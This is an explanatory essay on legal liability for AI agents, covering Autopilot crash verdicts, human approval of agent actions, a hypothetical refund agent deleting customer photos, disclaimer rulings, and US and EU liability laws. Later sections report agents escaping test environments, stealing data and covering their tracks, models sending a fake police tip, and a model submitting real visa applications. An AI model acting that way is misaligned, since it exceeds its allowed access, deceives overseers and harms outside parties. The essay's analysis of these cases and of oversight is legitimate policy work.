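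Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot order carmakers to change their products. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention.

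In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, Tesla maintained that operational limits did not apply to a system like Autopilot because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. An "ask" rule similarly leaves the user to judge where the limit is.

A jury considered that division of responsibility after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) recounts that George McGee was driving a Model S at about 62 miles per hour and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV. Autopilot was on, but McGee was pressing the accelerator,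 which overrode its speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on a road it was not designed for. CBT News reports that Tesla argued McGee alone was at fault.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter similar conduct. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

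Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged that court to overturn the verdict, partly because they oppose a legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, so the court may still overturn the verdict.

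The case offers some support for both views of declared limits. Having a human supervisor shifted much of the blame, since the jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee. But Tesla still bore the rest, and the punitive damages cost it far more than its share of the victims' losses. One jury's verdict cannot show how other courts would treat an agent whose user clicked "approve".

The comparison with agents is also imperfect, because a driver may have a second or two to notice a problem and brake, while software can wait hours for approval before sending an email. An approval step therefore gives a person a better chance of preventing harm than a driver has. Companies lose much of that advantage if reviewers get more requests than they can read.

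### When human approval prevents harm

People do stop some harmful actions. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of overreach. Of 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly about the trip, but only four refused the call to the airport.

That is a much better result than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The experiments differed too much for a direct comparison, but some differences may help explain the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each described in plain language with the relevant amount, recipient or data. Anthropic's testers were reviewing commands in the middle of a coding task, and some had already answered more than 50 prompts.

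People also seem to review some kinds of request more closely than others. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the figure suggests that they read the plans. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, offers two hypotheses for future research. The first is that developers review requests more closely and decide better when they can preview an action's effects. The second is that they review less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. The falling rejection rate in Anthropic's test is consistent with the second.

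Human approval is most likely to help when requests are rare, the consequences are clear, and the reviewer knows enough about the task to notice a problem. Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer for most users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The retailer can reserve employee review for emails that don't fit a fixed template. Suppose the agent writes 400 outside emails a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one. Reviewing them all would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the employee would probably start skimming. If 380 are delivery notices, the software can fill in a template and send them without review, as long as it checks the recipient against the order. Reviewing the other 20 would take ten minutes. The prompt for each should show the full message, the recipient and any attachments, and the employee should be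 free to reject it without justifying the delay. If the retailer never wants the agent to send out customer lists, it should block them rather than ask an employee to catch them.

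## How a declaration changes who pays for harm

Suppose the retailer also prints photo books and stores the pictures that customers upload. It promises on its website that the refund agent "cannot delete customer records", but the agent has a delete function, and the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt not to use it. When a customer asks the agent to close a duplicate account, it misreads the request and deletes 300 accounts, including their photos. The accounts belong to 100 professional photographers and 200 private customers, who each spend $300 on recovering or rescanning pictures, a total of $90,000.

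The retailer's written limit can affect the dispute that follows in four ways, one of which works against the retailer.

| Role of the declaration | What the parties have to prove | Result if the argument succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | Customers must prove carelessness, and the retailer cites its written ban in reply | The negligence claim fails and customers bear the loss |
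| Contract term | The retailer must show that customers agreed to a valid term | Customers bear whatever the term assigns to them |
| Condition of a statutory defense | The retailer must prove that it met the statute's conditions | Customers bear the loss even if they proved carelessness |
| Promise | Customers must show that the promise was false and, for some claims, that they relied on it | The retailer pays because of what it declared |

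### Evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence claim, the retailer would offer its ban as evidence that it had identified the risk of deletion and acted on it. The firm that built the agent might point to a manual advising deployers to switch off the delete function, and argue that the retailer ignored that advice.

The ban also helps the customers show that the harm was foreseeable, which negligence normally requires. *Acting with AI* describes how language models strain that test, since nobody can predict the exact mistake a model will make. But a business that wrote down a ban on deleting records can hardly argue that it never foresaw a deletion. The customers would then ask why the business relied on a prompt when an engineer could have removed the delete function.

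Courts have not settled how much credit a written instruction deserves compared with a technical block. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Under that approach, the $200 cap built into the refund tool would count in the retailer's favor, and the unenforced ban on deletion would probably count for little. They also warn that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they intended and foresaw.

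### Terms that move the loss

The retailer's terms of service might cap its liability at $100 per account and require customers to keep their own copies. If a court enforces the cap, the retailer pays at most $30,000 and the customers absorb the remaining $60,000, but the agent has still deleted the same number of photos.

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank blocks outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). That month the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The block can prevent harm, but the warning only affects who pays when an agent gets past it. Scalable Capital, a German bank, let customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude but limited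 the possible harm. Users had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not withdraw money (Hong, 2026).

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If the refund agent had emailed the photos to a stranger, the retailer could not apply its cap to claims from people who appear in them but never opened an account.

Parties can also disagree about what a term covers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. A clause that makes users pay for authorized bookings does not settle whether the user authorized this one. The example comes from the firm's analysis of S. 5051, a US Senate bill that would have the federal standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for giving an agent limited, verifiable and revocable consent. Such standards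 could leave a much clearer record of what the user had allowed.

### Conditions of a statutory defense

Legislators can also make a declaration part of a defense. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, describes a "carrot" approach that gives companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. The argument for immunity is that companies will be more open about their practices if openness cannot hurt them in court. The alternatives the group considers are to deter harm by assigning blame or to compensate victims from a no-fault scheme.

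Suppose a statute protected any business that could prove it had published its agent's limits and followed them. The retailer did publish a limit, so the parties would argue over whether putting a ban in a prompt counts as following it. If the statute required only a written policy, the retailer would win and the customers would bear the full $90,000, even after proving that the retailer had been careless. The defense would fail if the statute required a control outside the model. Statutes that reward published safety documents differ a good deal on whether a written policy is enough.

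### Promises that create liability

The retailer's promise that the agent "cannot delete customer records" was false, which gives some customers a claim they would not otherwise have had, possibly for negligent misrepresentation. According to *Acting with AI*, US claimants must show that a business supplied false information for someone's guidance, failed to take reasonable care over it, and caused a loss to a person who justifiably relied on it.

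A photographer who read the promise and canceled a backup service has a good chance of meeting that test. The information was false, the retailer published it to customers, and evidently nobody checked whether the delete function still worked. The canceled service is evidence of reliance, and the recovery bill is the loss. A customer who never read the page would fail the test because they could not have relied on it, even though the agent destroyed the same number of photos.

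The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers even if no injured customer sues. The AI LEAD Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would let the Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers for breach of an express warranty, a specific promise about a product. A summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the other grounds for suing.

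A precise limit is therefore riskier to publish than a vague one. A lawyer might replace "The agent cannot delete customer records" with "We take appropriate steps to help protect your data", because a claimant would struggle to prove the second sentence false. But the new wording would give engineers nothing to enforce. How often lawyers make such changes is an open question.

Companies also have some reason to avoid vague statements, which are weak evidence of care and would probably not satisfy a statute that requires specific safeguards. The retailer could also write, precisely and truthfully, that it instructs the agent not to delete records but has not disabled the delete function. Few companies would want to publish that, and some would disable the function instead.

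### Courts that rejected disclaimers

Companies often warn that the output of their AI products may be wrong. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich refused to let Google use that kind of warning as a defense. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, had falsely linked two German publishers to scams. One false claim was that a publisher ran subscription scams under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

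Google argued that users could check the information themselves and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. PPC Land reports three grounds for the decision: the summaries were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The court ordered Google not to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management.

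The facts were unfavorable to a disclaimer because Google's argument was about what users knew, while the injured parties were publishers, who could not make every user check. A user who ignored a clear warning and lost money would have a weaker case than the publishers did. The ruling also concerned published text and an order to stop repeating it, so it does not settle how a court would award damages for an agent's actions.

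In an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused to honor. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it lost. Schneier reports that the decision made the airline as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for the rest of its website. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because otherwise a company could avoid liability for mistakes by replacing employees with software.

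### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law, AB 316, rules out Air Canada's type of argument. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The retailer therefore cannot escape a claim by proving that its agent acted on its own when it ignored the ban on deletion.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defenses and evidence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The customers also still have to prove their claim, because removing one defense does not make the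 retailer liable.

Declared limits can still shift blame between people and companies. The retailer can cite the developer's claims about how reliably its model follows instructions, and the developer can cite the manual that told the retailer to disable the delete function. If a person approved the action, either company can cite that approval as evidence that the person was at fault. Such documents may even become more useful in California, because defendants who cannot blame the AI have more reason to blame each other.

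### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limits liability shields more strictly, but only for certain kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

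The developer of the refund agent would normally count as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product can also count as one, so the retailer might be liable too if it presented the agent as its own.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover a refund paid into the wrong account, because that is a purely financial loss. It covers the deleted family photos but not the photographers' work. Compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.

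Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. With the $100 cap, the retailer owed at most $30,000. If the retailer counted as a manufacturer and the 200 private customers proved their claims, it would owe them the full $60,000. The cap might still apply to the 100 photographers, in which case the retailer would owe them at most $10,000, bringing the total to at most $70,000.

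The declaration also affects whether the agent is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it. The promise that the agent could not delete records would raise that expectation. Advice to keep backups might lower it somewhat, but courts must also consider foreseeable use, and a manufacturer can foresee that many people will neglect their backups.

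Following a voluntary declaration is not a defense. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can sometimes argue that the defect arose only after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, although the injured person's own fault may.

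The directive also makes it harder for a company to hide that a safeguard is only symbolic. Once customers present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include tests showing that the agent often ignored its prompt. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

A company that compensates customers can seek repayment from another liable company, but a manufacturer can agree in advance, by contract, not to seek it from a small software supplier. National rules on contract and negligence still apply to losses outside the directive. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have addressed some of the remaining gaps, but the Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses those gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced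 AI?*, an interview with Jahangir (2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Where liability depends on carelessness, a court needs some way to judge an agent's safeguards. *Acting with AI* proposes the Reasonable Agent Standard, which judges care by what an agent's interface and architecture enforce. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared planning, in which people who act together keep their plans compatible and respond to each other as they go. The standard has four requirements:

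- Before a high-risk action, the agent must describe it and get confirmation. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, legally consequential or financially significant, and those that affect outsiders.
- When people may rely on the agent's advice, the interface must show its sources and uncertainty.
- During a long task, the system must periodically check that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
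- Whoever controls the logs must keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

The retailer would fail the confirmation requirement. Deleting 300 accounts is irreversible and affects 299 people who were not part of the conversation, yet the agent neither described the deletion nor waited for approval. The log would show that the customer asked to close one account. *Acting with AI* compares such a user to a client who specifies a result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for those methods, so responsibility would fall on the developer or deployer. If the retailer had kept no log, the court could hold that against it.

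Users can accept more risk by turning on an autonomous mode. If that choice is informed and specific, it may increase their share of the fault, but it would not excuse everything the agent does afterward. For instance, permission to send routine replies would not cover defamatory claims about a stranger.

The standard's main advantage is that a court could apply it without analyzing the model's internal reasoning. An expert could inspect the code, interface and logs to determine whether the required features were there. This would make it harder for the retailer to get credit for an unenforced ban.

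But an agent with approval prompts could pass an inspection of its features even if its users approved almost anything. Anthropic's test of such prompts showed that people who have answered many of them rarely reject a dangerous one. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts and calls for experiments. Courts could partly close this loophole by also asking how often users reject dangerous requests planted by a tester.

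The standard also leaves courts to decide difficult boundaries, such as whether a $180 refund is financially significant. The approval prompts in existing coding agents address technical risks and may not catch a purchase or a public accusation. No one has yet tested the framework systematically against court decisions. The framework also does not help a victim when the responsible company cannot pay.

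### The American debate after the 2026 incidents

The case of the deleted photos involved a business with customers, a contract and a promise, but in 2026 agents also harmed organizations that had no such relationship with the agents' developers. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of their test environments and hacked other companies. In the best-known case, the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Anthropic later disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

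On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm. Jahangir reported that month that the European Commission was also looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. But government pressure on developers does not settle whether victims have a right to compensation.

Senior US officials have favored liability over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, also argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules. The economic argument is that companies will look for risks and build protections before release if they expect to pay for harm (Axios, *Making companies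 liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

That argument works only if someone is liable. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent broke in without anyone asking it to. It is also unsettled whether the model's developer or the company using the agent should be held responsible for the break-in. Stanciuc quotes a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could commit acts that would be criminal if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Such gaps in the law do not cover every accident, and the owners of the deleted photos could still sue for negligence or misrepresentation.

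Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers. As 葉 describes it, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

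Under that bill, a published safety document could help either side. A system card reporting that a model is good at hacking would help prove that its developer knew of the danger, while a description of working safeguards would support the developer's defense. Some companies might test or publish less in response, but the words "should have known" limit the benefit, because a developer could still be liable for a danger it had avoided learning about.

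Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill, released in October, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* defends a similar approach by comparing frontier AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. If the law did the same for AI, written limits would help a developer mainly by preventing accidents.

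## Laws and bills that give protection in exchange for published safeguards

Some legislators have proposed that a developer that publishes its safeguards should owe victims nothing, even if it was careless. This is nearly the opposite of strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. The most ambitious example is Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced in February 2026. Whether such a law reduces harm depends largely on what it requires companies to do besides publish their safeguards.

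### The harms SB 3444 would have covered

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), protects developers from liability only for "critical harm". Critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

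The harm must also involve either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act by the model "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

An agent could easily cause harm in the latter way. Suppose one breaks into several factories' control systems without anyone's approval and destroys their machinery, and victims can show that its developer carelessly left out a safety test. If the machinery is worth $900 million, ordinary negligence law applies and the developer could owe the full amount, but if it is worth $1.1 billion, the developer could owe nothing. Lawmakers often use a high threshold to limit extra duties to the largest risks, but a high threshold in a liability shield takes away the victims' claim just when the harm becomes catastrophic.

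Human approval could also work against the developer. If an employee had approved each step of the break-in, the agent would arguably have acted with meaningful human intervention, so the bill's protection might not apply and the developer would have to blame the employee instead.

Only companies that train frontier models, or start training them, count as developers under the bill. A manufacturer that deployed the factory agent would therefore get no protection, and victims who could not recover damages from the developer would have more reason to sue the manufacturer.

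### What a developer would have to do besides publishing

A developer qualifies only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer would not lose its protection through ordinary carelessness. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the bill was "setting the bar very low". Lior explained that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind.

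The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until it releases the model, and publish a report at release that summarizes its test results. A company that announced a test and then skipped it would therefore lose its protection. This is the bill's main safeguard against purely symbolic adoption, but it is weak for several reasons:

- **The developer sets its own standard.** The protocol has to describe tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. It must cover "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so a developer could answer that it will not.
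- **The duty to follow the protocol ends at release.** A developer that deploys its own model must describe how it will monitor for critical harm and respond. On the bill's wording, it could then do no monitoring and keep its protection.
- **Similar models are exempt.** A developer needs no new documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.
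- **No one checks.** The bill names no agency to review the protocol and sets no penalty for ignoring it. In practice, a developer's compliance would come under scrutiny only after a catastrophe, when victims sued.

The recklessness condition could discourage thorough testing. Suppose a demanding test shows that a model can break into a factory network in three of ten attempts, and the developer releases it anyway. Victims could use that result to argue that the developer knew the risk and ignored it. A developer that planned and ran a much easier test, and found nothing, would have followed its protocol just as faithfully and would be harder to call reckless.

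To get the bill's protection, a developer would have to publish its own plan, follow it until the release date, and not knowingly ignore a serious danger. The protection would be the same whether or not the plan was demanding.

### The alternative routes

The bill offers other ways to meet its conditions. A developer that has written a similar protocol can commit to the safety and security rules from the codes of practice under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. Or it can sign an agreement with a US federal agency that gives the agency access to its models, helps the agency evaluate them and lets the government release information about evaluations of public models.

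Under the federal route, government testers might find dangers that the developer missed. But to keep its protection, the developer only has to certify to the state Attorney General that the agreement meets the bill's terms. It does not have to pass the evaluation or fix any dangers the testers find. A materially false statement in the certificate would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

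These routes are also loosely drafted. A developer that uses one is "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that grants the protection, which includes the ban on reckless conduct. Read literally, this wording might let a signed agreement protect even a reckless developer. A court would probably reject that reading, but victims would have to litigate the point.

A separate clause accepts compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers no immunity from victims' claims, but if a court found that law similar enough, a developer could claim immunity in Illinois by complying with it.

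### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. The company wanted to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). It also argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. But other critics had similar concerns. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who has argued for strict liability, told Munis that the bill gave "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from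 mass casualty liability* quotes a lawyer who feared that liability would be "reduced to compliance rituals".

The argument about a patchwork of state laws supports a single set of safety rules more than it supports immunity. A state can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own rules without limiting what victims can claim, as Illinois later did in SB 315.

In May 2026 OpenAI distanced itself from the liability safe harbor in a bill it had supported. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. Some people had taken the company's earlier silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

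That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill itself. Publishing a protocol was only a condition of protection, so a developer that published nothing would have broken no rule. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have required almost nothing of anyone. Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without voting on it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record of the bill (*SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315.

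### SB 315: publication without protection

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also relies on documents that developers write about themselves, but it makes those documents compulsory and gives no immunity in return. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers must begin filing a yearly disclosure statement, and all frontier developers must begin publishing a report with each new model and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework starts on January 1, 2028, as do annual independent audits.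 California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, so few of them will have to write one from scratch.

SB 315 closes some gaps in SB 3444. A developer must keep following its framework after releasing a model, and the framework must also cover risks from models the developer uses internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also explain its redactions where it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

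But developers still write their own standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the audits will test whether companies comply with these standards. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

SB 315 gives developers no protection from lawsuits. Section 30 preserves all duties and remedies under other laws, so a victim can still sue for negligence and could cite a broken promise in the framework as evidence of carelessness. However, victims cannot sue for a breach of SB 315 itself, because only the Attorney General can enforce it.

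Lawyers sometimes call one part of the Illinois law a safe harbor. It lets the state designate a federal standard that is at least as strict on incident reports and audits and meets some other conditions. A developer can then follow that standard instead of the Illinois rules, so it does not have to satisfy two regulators. The provision does not change what the developer owes people its model has harmed.

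### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they have implemented or complied with their published frameworks. It places a similar ban on all frontier developers for false statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 315 has the same bans and exception.

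The exception requires both honesty and reasonable care. Suppose an executive announces that the company tested a new model for hacking ability, as its framework requires, but the testing team had run out of time and skipped the test. The executive may have honestly believed this, but if nobody had asked the testing team, the belief was probably not reasonable, and the company could be liable for a penalty.

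Skipping the test would also be a violation, because both states can penalize a large developer for not following its own framework. A company therefore can't avoid a penalty by staying silent about a test it promised but didn't perform. SB 3444 had no comparable rule. A developer that made a false claim in its protocol might have lost its protection after a disaster, but it would have faced no penalty before then.

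SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois and New York both allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue. That penalty might not outweigh the profit from releasing a model a month earlier, though a public finding that a company lied about safety could cost it much more in lost customers and in court.

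The penalties apply to promises, so they give companies another reason to write vague ones. Both states specify the topics that a framework must cover, but neither can easily specify how firm each commitment must be.

The three states enforce these rules in broadly the same way. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California has no such express bar, but only its Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, and covered employees can sue over retaliation for reporting a problem. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework.

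### Other bargains

Texas offers a much smaller benefit than SB 3444 did. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans intentional misuse of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A business can defend itself against the state if it discovered the violation through testing, outside feedback or state guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the business substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from NIST. The Attorney General must also give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the business fixes the problem and documents the fix. The defense would not help the retailer whose refund agent deleted its customers' photos, because those customers would sue for negligence.

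Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a stricter test. A company could use its affirmative defense only if it found and fixed the violation and also followed a recognized risk framework. Companies that met the act's detailed requirements could be presumed to have taken reasonable care. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a scaled-back law on May 14, 2026, and Transformer describes that law as a replacement for the 2024 act. The 2024 defenses are therefore a useful example of drafting but not a guide to current Colorado law.

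The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, comes closest to rewarding publication alone. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI tool to serve a client. Developers would have to publish technical documents about the model, explain its known limits to professionals, and update this material within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

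The argument for this arrangement is that a doctor who understands a tool's limits can decide when to trust it. That is plausible if the warning is specific, for example that the tool often misses a certain type of fracture, but much less so if the doctor receives 80 pages of general warnings and has ten minutes per patient. In either case, the bill would move much of the blame from the developer to the doctor, whom the patient could still sue.

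Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified at the time of the harm could use the certificate as an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage. Developers would find it harder to get this protection with a document they wrote themselves, provided that the certifying body is strict. In 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot program of similar verification bodies, according to Transformer.

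| Law or proposal | What the company must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and test summary, follow the protocol until release, and not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally | Immunity from liability for critical harm | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, undergo audits | No protection from victims' lawsuits | Starts January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
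| Texas AI law | Discover its own violation by an approved method | Defense against state penalties | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Find and fix the violation and follow a recognized risk framework | Defense against state enforcement | Superseded by a May 2026 law |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish technical documents and known limits, and keep them current | Immunity from some suits when professionals use the tool | Bill from June 2025 |
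| California SB 813, first version | Obtain a certificate from an approved private body | Defense to claims for injury or property damage | Proposal from 2025 |
| White House advice | Report serious incidents | Limits on liability to regulators for 12 months or more | Advice to agencies, November 2026 |

SB 3444 offered one of the largest benefits in the table and set one of the weakest conditions. Texas and Colorado required companies to find actual violations but protected them only from state enforcement.

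### The White House and incident reports

The White House offers companies protection for reporting incidents rather than for publishing their plans. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites an official's account of a closed meeting of the Super Intelligence Force on November 12. Task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. They argued that the usual standards for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

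A month earlier, the administration had relied on threats, telling AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The details of the November advice are uncertain because they come from an anonymous official rather than a published order. Accounts of the meeting also differ in emphasis. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a discussion of how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) lists banking, energy and emergency services as examples. Protecting a bank that reports an attack on itself is quite different from protecting a developer whose model carried out the attack.

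Limits on regulatory liability would not by themselves stop victims from suing or require a company to fix the cause of an incident, though regulators could use incident reports to look for patterns and warn others.

Companies sometimes report without such an incentive. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

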